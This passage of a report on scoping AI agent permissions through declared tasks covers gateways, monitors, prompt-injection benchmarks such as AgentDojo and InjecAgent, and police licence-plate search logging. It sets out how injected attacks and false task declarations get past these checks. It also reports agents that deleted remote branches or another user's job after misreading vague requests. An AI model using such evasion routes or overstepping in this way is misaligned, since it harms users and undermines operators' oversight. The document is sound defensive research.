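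Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, also restrict who can supply each part of the task. Their system, IntentCap, uses a language model to propose a short-lived permission for one operation. A deterministic program then checks that the proposal only narrows what the user authorized. The user must supply the goal and the permitted destinations, but text from a document can supply values, such as the contents of a spreadsheet. On ticket 4471, the complaint could supply the disputed meter reading but not the number of the account to open.

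When Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing benchmarks, IntentCap approved nothing unsafe. When they treated all sources of information as equally trusted, the checker accepted 3,593 of the 3,823 events it should have refused, or 94%. The results are preliminary, and the researchers haven't tested attackers who adapt to the design. They also assume the user's own selections can be trusted, so an employee with a pretext could still select the ex-partner's account.

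The agent's plan is a poor guide to how much access the company should allow. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) describe an agent that could draft a report locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. If the agent plans to use the service, permissions that exactly fit that plan are still excessive, because the agent could have drafted the report locally.

Tschantz and colleagues show how to start from the purpose instead. They modelled a regional store of medical records, where a physician could prepare for future patients by reading their records or by studying medical literature. If a typical patient has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the physician, reading that patient's record serves treatment only if it helps about 9,700 times as much as studying. A hospital could turn this into a rule that physicians shouldn't read the records of people they have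 no particular reason to expect as patients. The method is better suited to writing rules than to checking actions as they happen, because one audit of a version with 16,250 states took about four to seventy minutes on a laptop.

A scope can also be too narrow. *A Declarative Framework for Specifying and Enforcing Purpose-aware Policies* (2015) adopts the view of purpose as planning and requires a system to check both whether the user may take the action for the stated purpose and whether the user can achieve that purpose. If the scope of ticket 4471 left out the tariff, the agent could open the account but couldn't recalculate the bill. With the second check, the company could detect this before the agent started work.

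### The formal version in *Bounded Agents*

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the narrow-only rule a formal version. In this design, a gateway outside the model checks every tool call against a signed record of what the session may do. The record includes a scope

S = (R, A, D, X)

where R is the set of permitted resources, A the set of permitted action types, such as reading or sending, and D the set of permitted data classes. X is the set of pairs of action types that a session must not combine. When one agent delegates work to another, the gateway keeps only the resources, action types and data classes that both the delegating agent's scope and the new agent's role allow. It also adds their bans together. A dispatching agent therefore can't give the support agent more access than it has itself.

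The declared task goes into another part of the record, called the intent specification and written Ψ. Whoever starts the session supplies it in advance, and the model can't change it. For ticket 4471, it might contain:

- an objective in words, such as "resolve the billing complaint in ticket 4471";
- patterns for the permitted resources, which would cover the complainant's account, its meter readings and the tariff;
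- permitted action sequences, which the gateway matches by action type, here reading and issuing a credit;
- resources that the agent must not touch even if another field allows them, such as the customer's bank details;
- optionally, a map from action types to resources, so that the agent can read the tariff but issue a credit only on the account.

Let R_Ψ and A_Ψ be the resources and action types that Ψ permits. Muruaga's refinement proposition is:

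If R_Ψ ⊆ R and A_Ψ ⊆ A, then for every action a, Admit_Ψ(a) ⇒ Admit_S(a).

A declared task can permit only actions that the scope already permits, because every resource and action type in the declaration must be in the scope. The system checks this when it creates the session record, so a declaration that includes a resource outside the scope fails before the agent does anything.

The proposition doesn't depend on the written objective, so a declaration can pair a false objective with valid resource patterns. A company can also set the gateway to log departures from the declared task instead of blocking them. If a session has no intent specification, the gateway applies only its other conditions, so there is an advantage to leaving the declaration out. A company that adopts this design should refuse to start sessions without one.

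### The exception for banned combinations

Banning pairs of actions addresses a weakness of checking each action separately. An agent that may read confidential accounts and send external mail can leak an account without exceeding either permission. If X contains the pair (read, send externally), the gateway refuses to let one session do both. Muruaga proves that such bans prevent every prohibited outcome if each of those outcomes requires a banned pair and the gateway handles requests one at a time.

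Some honest tasks need a banned pair, however. To email the complainant a corrected bill, the support agent has to read the account and send a message outside the company. Muruaga therefore lets the declaration lift the ban. If O(Ψ) is the set of pairs for which the declaration explicitly authorizes both action types, the gateway enforces

X_eff = X \ O(Ψ)

which means the original bans without the pairs in O(Ψ).

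In this case, the declaration adds a permission, because a session that declares both reading and external sending can combine them, while the same session without the declaration can't. The refinement proposition doesn't rule this out, because its proof covers resources and action types but not combinations. Muruaga's summary that intent "only restricts, never widens" is therefore true of single actions but not of pairs.

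An employee with a pretext could use the exception to send account data out of the company. A vague declaration could lift more bans. One that names n action types can lift up to n(n − 1)/2, and one that names every type in the scope can lift them all. The exception is risky even when the declaration is honest, because an outsider who hijacks the agent during the session can take advantage of the lifted ban.

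Muruaga does limit the exception. The gateway fixes O(Ψ) before the session starts, so an injected instruction can't lift more bans. A declaration also can't lift bans on ordered sequences of action types, such as reading data, writing it to a file and then sending it internally. Resource limits still apply, and an action with a high enough impact score needs a single-use approval for that exact action.

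How much these limits help depends on the policy. For office tasks, Muruaga's evaluation used seven banned pairs and eight banned sequences. For InjecAgent, a suite of injection attacks, it used eight banned pairs and no banned sequences, so a declaration that lifted all the pair bans would leave no combinations banned.

With the full list of banned pairs, none of InjecAgent's 544 data-stealing attacks succeeded, but when Muruaga removed one pair, 39.9% did. The experiment was meant to measure the effect of an incomplete policy rather than a false declaration, but a false declaration that lifted the ban on that pair would have left the gateway with the same list.

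A company could avoid much of this risk by defining narrower action types. For example, it could give the support agent a tool that only sends a corrected bill to the address on file, and treat this as a separate type from sending external mail. It could then keep the ban on reading accounts and sending general mail. Muruaga says that finer types allow tighter enforcement, though the company would have to define and maintain them.

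### Results against a compromised agent

Muruaga tested the gateway without relying on the model to resist attacks. The AgentDojo benchmark specifies the tool calls that would carry out each attack. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test software inserted the attack call directly, as if an attacker controlled the model. Muruaga ran this test on 609 pairs of a user task and an attack, with and without the gateway, using Claude Haiku 4.5.

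Without the gateway, between 75% and 100% of attempts to send data or money out succeeded, depending on the type of attack. With it, none did, mainly because of the bans on combinations. The declared task mattered more for attacks that needed only one harmful action. The success rate of destructive attacks, such as deleting files, fell from 38.6% to 4.0%. The rate for manipulation, such as adding calendar events or changing scheduled payments, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

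Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same class of action as the legitimate task (12 created calendar events and two changed scheduled payments). The other four were able to delete files because the policy didn't ban combining reading with deleting.

The 14 cases reflect a kind of vagueness that a company can measure before it deploys the check. A declaration that permits "write" allows many changes besides the one the task needs. On ticket 4471, an action type called "update account" would let the agent correct a meter reading but might also let it change where the company sends refunds.

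The gateway did worse against InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm attacks, of which 60.4% succeeded. It doesn't check the details of each call, such as the recipient of a payment, so it can't stop a harmful call that fits the permitted type and resource.

The AgentDojo test also used a fairly simple attacker, who inserted the attack at a fixed point and didn't respond to refusals. Muruaga acknowledges that the gateway wouldn't catch a prohibited combination if an attacker split it across sessions. All the user tasks in the benchmark were honest, so the results don't show how much someone could gain from the exception by declaring a false task.

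The gateway also prevented some legitimate work. Muruaga measured this on 949 pairs of tasks and attacks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every action that needed approval, while the interactive setting simulated human approval. The share of user tasks that the agent completed was:

| | No gateway | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
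| Banking | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

Across all the pairs, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. At the electricity company, staff would get back about one extra ticket in twelve if completion fell by 8.6 points. These figures cover the whole gateway, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from checking the declared task. Completion might fall further at first in a new deployment, because Muruaga corrected unworkable policies for these domains before the final runs.

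### Unlocking access in an emergency

Suppose a customer tells the support agent that the company is about to cut off their electricity over an unpaid bill and that someone in the house depends on a ventilator. The agent doesn't have permission to postpone the disconnection, and nobody who does is available. Under the narrow-only rule, declaring an emergency doesn't give the agent that permission.

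There is a good case for making an exception. Let p be the share of declared emergencies that are real, H the harm that access prevents in a real emergency, and M the harm it causes in a false one. Unlocking access reduces harm on average if

pH > (1 − p)M

When H is fifty times M, this holds even if only one in fifty declared emergencies is real. Some hospitals accept a similar trade-off when they let physicians open any record in an emergency and audit the access later.

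But p may fall once people learn that declaring an emergency unlocks access. Harm can also grow quickly, because an agent could accept the same false claim many times before anyone reviews it. A later audit may deter a physician who could lose a job but is less likely to deter an anonymous customer. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that an agent does not fear an audit, so a company has to enforce limits on its access directly.

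One proposal is to give the agent a small baseline of access and let it request more within an envelope that its owner sets in advance. Extra access expires automatically, and each grant is deducted from a limited budget. The deduction grows as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. If one of these is already present, the deduction is multiplied by 1.5, and if two are present, it is multiplied by 3. The system always refuses a request that would add the third. It keeps counting sensitive data as present after the agent's access expires, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

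Parkinson and colleagues haven't tested this proposal, and their example of a forbidden combination would be too strict for the support agent. The agent reads a customer's complaint, which is untrusted input, uses a sensitive account, and makes a change by issuing a credit. Under that rule, a person at the company would have to issue the credit instead.

The envelope is still useful. If the company includes postponing a disconnection in it, a declared emergency only activates access that the company has already decided to offer. The narrow-only rule then applies to the envelope instead of to the agent's usual permissions. The company should therefore assume, when choosing the envelope, that a liar could obtain anything in it.

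*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* cites a Cloud Security Alliance draft that similarly proposes temporary access with a limited scope after a declaration. The paper's own experiments show that an approval should work only once. An early version of its prototype let agents reuse approvals, and the measured blocking rate rose from 77.8% to 100% when approvals became single-use.

The company could require someone other than the declarer to approve access outside the envelope. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system where a language model writes a policy from the user's task and proposes changes as work continues. A logical solver determines whether each change narrows or expands the agent's access. Narrower policies take effect automatically, while expansions need explicit approval.

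Only 6% of the changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could plausibly review them. But Shi and colleagues point out that honest and hostile requests for more access arrive through the same channel. The approver would need evidence besides the request itself.

The company should also consider whether it can reverse the action. If it postpones a disconnection because of a false claim, it may lose a few days' payment, but it can still disconnect the customer later. It can't undo the disclosure of someone's address because, as Wei and Xiong note, revoking access doesn't recall information the agent has already released. The company could reasonably let the agent postpone a disconnection on a customer's word but require a second person's approval before it discloses an address.

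## Making the declared task specific enough to check

The rule P ∩ T allows only actions that both the agent's permissions (P) and the declared task (T) cover. A declaration therefore narrows access only if it excludes some action that the permissions allow. How specific it is depends on how much it excludes, however long or detailed it sounds.

### Counting what a declaration excludes

Suppose the support agent can take 12 types of action, such as reading a bill or issuing a credit, on any of 50,000 customer accounts. The declared task "Help customers with their accounts" allows all 600,000 combinations of action and account. Naming one customer and three actions in the declaration reduces that number to three.

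The percentage excluded isn't a very useful score, because any declaration that names a single customer excludes more than 99.9% of the pairs. A logarithm separates declarations better:

specificity = log₂(|P| / |P ∩ T|)

A declaration's score is the number of times it halves the set of possible actions. "Help customers" scores 0, and the declaration that allows three customer-action pairs scores 17.6. Naming the customer alone scores 15.6, while naming the three actions alone scores only 2.

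Researchers measure access policies in much the same way. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (2025) defines a policy's permissiveness as the number of requests it allows. Software computes this number by translating the policy into a logical formula and counting the solutions. It can also compare two policies by looking for requests that only one of them allows. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) lists tools that already do this, including Quacky, which counts requests, and Zelkova, which compares policies for Amazon's cloud.

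The comparison may be more useful than the count. If someone changes "the complainant's account" to "accounts at the complainant's address", a reviewer could see which accounts the new wording adds. But these tools need a formal policy, so a person or a language model first has to translate the ordinary sentence into one, and a mistake in the translation makes the count wrong.

The count also treats all pairs as equally harmful. Reading the meters of 40 houses makes 40 pairs, and changing where the company sends one customer's refunds makes only one, but the change could do far more damage. The company could give each pair a harm weight h and add up the weights of everything the declaration admits:

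H(T) = Σ h(action, account), over all pairs in P ∩ T

With a weight of 1 for a meter reading and 500 for a change of refund details, the totals are 40 and 500. These weights are guesses, but rough guesses are better than treating the two actions as equal. The company could also list actions the monitor should stop, such as opening a neighbour's account, and count how many each declaration excludes. This count measures vagueness more directly, but it only covers misuse that someone thought to list.

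### Which omissions do the most damage

Experiments with coding agents also suggest that naming the object matters most. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested requests for routine software operations, such as deleting old branches or rolling back a release. Each of the 69 tasks had 32 versions, which differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its object, and whether a mistake could spread to shared systems. The correct action was the same in every version of a task. The researchers gave all 2,208 prompts to five combinations of agent program and model.

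When the request identified a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With the vaguest targets, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1% of those runs. Vagueness about the action mattered less, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%. Agents still acted in about 60% of runs with the vaguest targets, compared with about 71% of those with a unique target. Most of the models were small, so stronger models may act on vague requests less often or choose the right target more often.

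The same vagueness led agents to exceed the necessary scope more often on shared systems. They did so in 14% to 38% of runs when the task changed a single bounded object, such as a branch. For tasks that involved shared systems, such as traffic routing or alerts, the figures were 60% and 77%. The electricity company's tariffs are also shared, because editing one tariff record changes the bill of everyone who pays that tariff.

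Leaving out limits causes a less visible failure. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and the others made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. Context here means information such as which data source to use, and constraints are rules about permitted actions and access. The researchers ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and agent software, for a total of 20,160 runs. These are the results for the complete version and four of the others:

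| Version of the request | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A user who leaves out the goal will probably notice, because the agent usually doesn't finish the work. Missing constraints are harder to notice, because the agent finishes about as often without them and the user has no obvious reason to check how it did the work.

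Nobody had told the agents the rules, so the 4.7% doesn't mean that they disobeyed. The tasks also included tools that reached protected information, so agents had many chances to break an unstated rule. But a monitor that has only the declaration can't enforce one either.

Answering the agents' questions wouldn't have solved this problem. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of fully answering every request for clarification. The share of runs that both completed the task and obeyed the constraints would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. They advise users to state the permitted operations and data access first. This advice also suits declarations, because people asked to describe a task will naturally start with its goal.

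### Gaps that the agent fills by guessing

Anthropic gives two examples from its internal incident log of agents interpreting vague requests too broadly. When one user asked for help to "clean up old branches", the agent listed the branches on the remote server, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. When another user said "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although that job could have belonged to someone else.

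Auto mode treats the agent's own choices as unauthorized, so permission to cancel a job doesn't let the agent choose which one. A vague request therefore gives the agent less freedom under this rule, whereas it would give the agent more under a monitor that accepts anything related to the request.

The rule can't apply to every detail, because an agent that had to ask about each file name would be useless. The monitor has to judge which choices matter. A company can make this easier by deciding in advance which details an agent may never choose. For the support agent, these would include the account number and the destination of a payment.

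When one agent delegates work to another, the second agent receives the instruction where a user's message would normally be, so everything in it looks authorized, including any details the first agent guessed. Auto mode therefore checks the instruction at the handoff, while it can still identify the details that an agent chose. For example, if the dispatching agent at the electricity company guesses an account number from a customer's surname, the declared task will be specific but may name the wrong customer.

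*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) provides a more precise test for such guesses. It defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context don't determine a single intended course of action. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some pending requests, and the agent pays overdue tickets. Declining the pending requests would fit the instruction equally well, so the agent had no good reason to choose payment.

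Their system, ProvenanceGuard, checks whether the tool suits the current step and whether details such as amounts and recipients can be traced to the context. An action that passes both checks is admissible. If t is the tool and a its details, the last check requires that

there is no different action (t′, a′) that is also admissible for this step.

A language model makes this last judgment without seeing the agent's proposed action, so that it doesn't simply find reasons to support it.

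The researchers tested ProvenanceGuard with 11 models. On 148 recorded sessions with unjustified actions, mostly caused by missing information, a model simply prompted to judge the action missed 44.3%, while ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. The improvement was smaller on 62 sessions from an office benchmark, which had a wider mix of mistakes than ProvenanceGuard was designed to catch. There the miss rate fell from 32.4% to 18.7%.

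There is less evidence on false alarms. The researchers had labelled only 34 sessions as acceptable, and ProvenanceGuard interrupted 14.5% of them, compared with 10.9% for the simple prompt. It did better on 326 office sessions in which the agent had completed its task, interrupting 13.0% compared with the simple prompt's 31.2%. Some of those requests may have been vague, so some of the interruptions may have been justified.

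ProvenanceGuard skips actions that only read information, so the support agent would need a separate check on the accounts it opens. But the test also applies to the wording of declarations. "Correct the bill on this account" names one object but leaves open whether the agent should pay a refund or issue a credit against the next bill, so the declaration should specify which.

### The parts of a checkable declaration

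A declaration that a monitor can check has six parts: the object, the permitted actions, limits on those actions, exclusions, an end condition and an expiry time. "Help customers with their accounts" has none of them except a very broad object. For ticket 4471, the company could replace it as follows:

| Part | Wording for ticket 4471 | What the monitor can now refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The complainant's account, by number | Access to the other 49,999 accounts |
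| Permitted actions | Read bills, read meter readings, issue a credit | The other nine types of action |
| Limits | Records from the past 18 months; one credit of up to £150 | A larger credit, or several small ones |
| Exclusions | Bank details and previous addresses | Access to these, even if a later change allows more actions |
| End condition | The company posts the credit, or the agent passes the ticket to a person | Further access once the complaint is settled |
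| Expiry | Four hours after the session starts | Access through a session that nobody closed |

Naming the account reduces the admitted pairs from 600,000 to 12, and listing the actions reduces them to three. The remaining parts don't change the count, but they reduce the harm those three pairs can do. For instance, a credit of £5 and a credit of £5,000 are the same pair. Without limits, a monitor is likely to miss attacks that resemble the legitimate task, like the 14 that got past Muruaga's gateway.

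Exclusions are useful even when the declaration already lists what the agent may do, because that list can change or turn out to be broader than it looked. If "read bills" opens a page that also shows the customer's bank details, and the declaration excludes those details, the company knows it needs to hide them. Excluding something the agent could never access adds nothing, so a long list of exclusions isn't evidence of a specific declaration.

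The end condition and the expiry time cover different cases. If the agent settles the complaint in ten minutes, the end condition stops it from reading the account for the remaining hours. If it gets stuck and never meets the end condition, only the expiry time closes the session.

The declaration reads: "Resolve the billing complaint in ticket 4471. On the complainant's account, read bills and meter readings from the past 18 months and issue one credit of up to £150. Don't access bank details or previous addresses. Stop when the company has posted the credit, the ticket has gone to a person, or four hours have passed, whichever comes first." The company would store the account number and the limits in separate fields so that ordinary software could check them. A language model would then only have to judge questions the fields don't cover, such as whether a credit is the right way to settle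 this complaint.

### When people write their own rules

A company could ask users to set the limits themselves, but they may not commit to any. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people who didn't work in software as they supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and another decided only the cases that an automated reviewer passed on. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

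The people who wrote rules blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for those who decided every action and 54% for those with the automated reviewer. The difference between the rule-writing and automated-reviewer groups wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until the agent asked. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

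Part of the problem was that the categories were too broad. Spending money covered both the airport ride the user had requested and a lounge pass nobody had asked for, so "allow" would have let both through and "never" would have blocked both. The rules specified a type of action but no object or limit. Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, amount, purpose or type of data, but didn't test them.

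Breadth is only part of the explanation. Every action that accessed private information was overreaching, so "never" would not have blocked anything these users needed, but only 10 of 35 chose it. They didn't know in advance which actions the rule would cover, so it was reasonable not to choose an absolute ban.

The study has other weaknesses. No real money or data was at stake, and Yan recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, so the assignment wasn't fully random. The study is still a good reason not to give declarers a few broad categories and expect a useful boundary. The company should fill in as much as it can from the ticket and ask the declarer only for the missing details.

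### The legal test of a specified purpose

Since 1995, European data protection law has required organizations to collect personal data only for "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes, which they must decide on by the time they collect it. A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough to show which uses of the data it includes and excludes, so that someone can assess whether the organization has obeyed the law. "Improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research" are usually too vague without more detail.

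How much detail an organization needs to give about its purpose depends on the context. A boutique that posts an annual catalogue to 200 customers can explain its marketing in a sentence or two. A large online retailer that profiles customers across Europe has to say much more, including its profiling criteria. Extra length doesn't necessarily help, since a long legalistic notice can consist mostly of disclaimers. An organization can also state a general purpose and divide it into narrower ones. For example, processing a benefit claim includes verifying the claimant's identity and checking their eligibility.

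Industry has resisted the standard. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, repeated the four examples of vague purposes in draft guidelines for online services, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB begins consultation on new guidelines*. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, objected that there is "nothing unclear" about using data to improve products and services, and that there is no evidence that people misunderstand it.

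This may be true, but it doesn't answer the regulators' concern. People can understand "improving our services" and still be unable to name a use of their data that it rules out. "Help customers with their accounts" is also easy to understand, but it is just as hard to name anything it rules out.

The legal test isn't strict enough for a single session, though. "Handling billing complaints" would probably be an adequate purpose for the company's customer database, but as a session's declared task it would allow access to every account. Regulators also have time to investigate a vague or misleading purpose and work out the real one from the facts and from what people could reasonably have expected. A monitor has to decide before the next action runs, so the company should clear up any vagueness before the session starts.

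### When to ask, allow reading or refuse

Requiring specific declarations makes exploratory work difficult, because people can't describe that work in advance. If a customer writes only that a bill "looks wrong", the cause might be an estimated reading, the wrong tariff or a swapped meter. Police officers who give "investigation" as their reason for a search face a similar difficulty.

Narrow declarations also need more amendments. If the company handles 1,000 tickets a day and 15% need something outside the declaration, someone has to review 150 amendments. At two minutes each, that is five hours of work. A reviewer who starts approving them out of habit will cancel much of the benefit of the narrow declarations. If most tickets of a certain kind need the same amendment, the company should add it to the standard declaration for that kind.

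The company should ask for clarification when the declarer probably knows the missing detail and can give it in a short answer, such as which account the complaint concerns. It shouldn't rely on the agent to ask. The form that collects the declaration can instead require an account number and a credit limit every time. Ji and colleagues found that agents asked more often as the target became vaguer, but didn't consistently do so as the intended action became vaguer. They explain that an agent can list the possible targets and ask which one the user meant, while a vague action gives it nothing definite to ask about. The same model also asked questions in 31.8% of runs with one agent program and 10.5% with another, perhaps because only the first had a built-in way to ask.

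When nobody knows the answer yet, as with the bill that "looks wrong", giving the agent a short read-only phase is better than asking a question. The agent could have fifteen minutes to read the bills and meter readings on that one account, without sending messages outside the company. It would then propose a specific declaration for the correction. Since the agent chose the details, someone with the authority to approve them should do so before the declaration takes effect.

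A read-only phase is safer for a programmer's own files than for customer records, because an employee who wants an ex-partner's address only needs to read it. For customer records, the phase must still be limited to one named account, and the company should verify the complaint before the phase begins.

The company should refuse a ticket if the declarer still can't name an object when asked, or if the vague part concerns something irreversible or shared, such as a tariff. An honest customer may not know an account number, so a refused ticket should go to a staff member who can help find it. The company should also refuse a request to look through all accounts for "anything unusual", even if the work is read-only. If it needs such a search, it can run one as a separate job on records without names or addresses.

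## Choosing free text, a menu or a structured template

A company can ask the declarer to write a sentence, pick a reason from a menu, or fill in a record with typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value, such as an account number or an amount in pounds. The format determines how much of the checking ordinary software can do and how people are likely to get round the checks.

| Form | What ordinary software can check | What it can't check | How people game it |
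|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Whether the field is empty or contains a banned word | What the text means | Vague words, jokes, or leaving out the revealing detail |
| Menu of reasons | Whether the reason is on the list and open to this person | Whether it is the real reason, or which case it concerns | Picking any acceptable entry |
| Typed record | Whether each action fits the stated object, action, amount and time | Whether the stated values are the right ones | False values, or limits wider than the task needs |

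The best evidence on how people respond to these forms comes from Flock Safety, an American company that tried several of them on the same users within about a year.

### Free text in Flock's search system

Flock sells roadside cameras that record the licence plates of passing cars, and police search the records to find out where a car has been. It has installed more than 120,000 cameras and serves about 7,000 law enforcement customers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Most of these agencies share their data nationally, so one search can cover thousands of towns.

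An officer who logs in can search for any license plate, including an ex-partner's, and only the stated reason distinguishes police work from private curiosity. Flock Safety said in July 2025 slides for New Mexico's legislature that every search required a reason or a case number, and that its audit trail kept the reason indefinitely.

Officers could type almost anything as a reason. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, examined 11.4 million nationwide searches from a six-month period. More than 14% of them, about 1.6 million, gave only the word "investigation" as the reason, according to the American Civil Liberties Union. Many of these searches were probably legitimate, but the word fits almost anything a police officer might do. One officer searched 19,000 cameras across 1,558 cities and entered "LMAO" as the reason, according to Tech Times UK's *A Cop Searched 19,000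 Flock Cameras Across 1,558 Cities. His Reason* (2026). Another wrote "idk", according to TechSpot's *Records show police justified Flock license plate searches* (2026).

Outsiders learned much more from the honest entries. EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district, and that officers at 26 agencies had searched for cars because of noise complaints. In Texas, an official searched 83,345 cameras with the note "had an abortion, search for female". Police described the case as a missing-person investigation, but documents EFF obtained showed that deputies had opened a death investigation and consulted prosecutors about charging the woman.

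This exposure gave officers a reason to write less. The ACLU points out that the Texas search would never have become news if the official had left out one word. It also quotes a text message from an officer who had lost access to a colleague's Flock account. Someone had apparently drawn attention to the account by entering "immigration" as a reason while using it.

When EFF asked the police in Delhi Township, Ohio, about 35 searches connected with school residency, the department said it would change how officers documented such searches, to increase accountability and avoid confusion. The change may do that, but an outsider can't easily tell better documentation from more careful wording.

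These are individual cases, so they don't show how common the effect is. But the incentive is clear, because an honest entry can embarrass the person who wrote it, while a vague one like "investigation" never will. An electricity company that uses a reason field could reverse this incentive by rejecting vague entries immediately. If an honest request goes too far, the company could also refuse it without disciplining the person who made it.

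### Word filters and optional case numbers

Some states forbid their police to share license plate data for immigration enforcement or abortion cases. In June 2025 Flock introduced a filter that compared the stated reason for a search with a list of prohibited terms. Colwell told police customers in *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety* that if the reason contained one of these terms, the search returned no data from the protected agency. Thomas (2025) argued in *Policy Pulse*, a series on Flock's website, that such filters improve on audits because they block a prohibited search before it runs.

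The filter acts earlier than an audit, but it only stops people who state the prohibited purpose. Officers quickly found that it accepted "investigation" and even "hehehe", according to the ACLU (2026). In July 2025, Flock agreed with Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon to filter searches of his state's data. By October he considered the agreement "meaningless" because the filters were so easy to get round. A language model could reject "hehehe", but it would still accept a plausible false reason.

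In July 2025 Flock also let agencies require a case number with each search. This reduced vagueness better, since a case number refers to one investigation. But officers can invent a number or enter the wrong one. The ACLU cites reports from civil rights lawyers that some officers enter incorrect case numbers for body-camera footage they want to bury. It also objects that the public can't interpret a number without the case file, so replacing "immigration" with a number would make the log less informative to them.

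A genuine case number can be vague too. A police order published by the City of San Diego (2025) requires officers to enter a case or event number connected with a crime. Under the order, a number opened for an incident lasting several hours isn't specific enough to support a search. An officer could enter such a number truthfully for many unrelated searches.

In October 2025 Flock let agencies remove both the reason and the case number from the search logs they publish. Thomas explained that officers sometimes put sensitive details of active investigations in the reason field. That concern is legitimate, but public logs have also exposed misuse. Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* describes a Milwaukee officer whose victims found nearly 180 searches by looking up their own plates on a website that collects these logs. In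 two other cases, reporters noticed unusual patterns in the data. Agencies could protect sensitive details by removing only those entries or by delaying publication until the investigation ends.

### The offence menu

In December 2025 Flock added a menu of offences, adapted from the categories that US police use to report crime statistics. Officers must choose one or more offences (Thomas, 2025, *Offense Type Dropdown*). They no longer have to write a reason unless their agency requires it or they choose "Other". Thomas presented the menu as a way to make audits more consistent without slowing officers down.

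The menu stops officers from entering nonsense such as "hehehe" as a purpose. It also lets an auditor count searches by offence without interpreting thousands of phrases. But according to the ACLU, it simply gave officers a list of acceptable purposes to choose from, whether or not the one they chose was accurate.

This objection seems right, and a menu also makes careless and dishonest searches harder to find. An auditor who sees a free-text entry such as "LMAO" knows to look into that search. An officer who would have typed that has to pick an offence from the menu instead, so the entry looks like everyone else's.

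The menu also does little to limit the search. An officer who selects "stolen vehicle" can still enter any plate, so the choice scores 0 on the logarithmic measure of specificity. The software could make the entry more useful by restricting these searches to cars reported stolen.

The wording of the entries matters too. The City of Oceanside, in California, requires a case or incident number and one of five reasons. It tells officers not to type generic entries such as "Investigation", but the first reason on its menu, "Criminal Investigation", is almost as vague. The menu also includes training, for which officers may enter "Training" as the case number. Designers should look carefully at any such exception, because users can avoid the stricter field by choosing it. Trainees could search invented records instead of real ones.

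### Case codes, anomaly detection and lockouts

In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers faced accusations, charges or convictions for misusing licence-plate readers, in many cases to follow partners or ex-partners. About a week later Flock's chief executive announced further changes, set out in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026). By the end of 2026, every police search will need a case code. Agencies can bypass this in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. Every agency must also use Audit Assistance, a tool that looks for abnormal searches. If an account's activity meets certain criteria, Flock will suspend the account until an administrator has reviewed it.

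On the available evidence, officers enter the codes and Flock doesn't match them to police records. Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that officers must enter a code from their department's records management system. Neither their report nor Langley's announcement describes a connection between Flock and that system, though the requirement could suggest one. The Record's *Flock tightens privacy controls amid scandals over officer abuse* found it unclear how the company would stop officers from lying about the reason for a search.

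Audit Assistance flags an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers, according to *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* (Kantra, 2026). This could expose an officer who makes up a new number for each search, but not one who keeps using the same plausible number.

Langley said the results were promising at agencies that already required case codes, but he gave no figures. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he had expected state and local lawmakers to make Flock's optional safeguards compulsory, but that they hadn't. In the same article, Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the case-number requirement but argued that it should be required by law rather than left to a company. The ACLU was less impressed because Flock was requiring a measure that it hadn't shown to work when it was optional.

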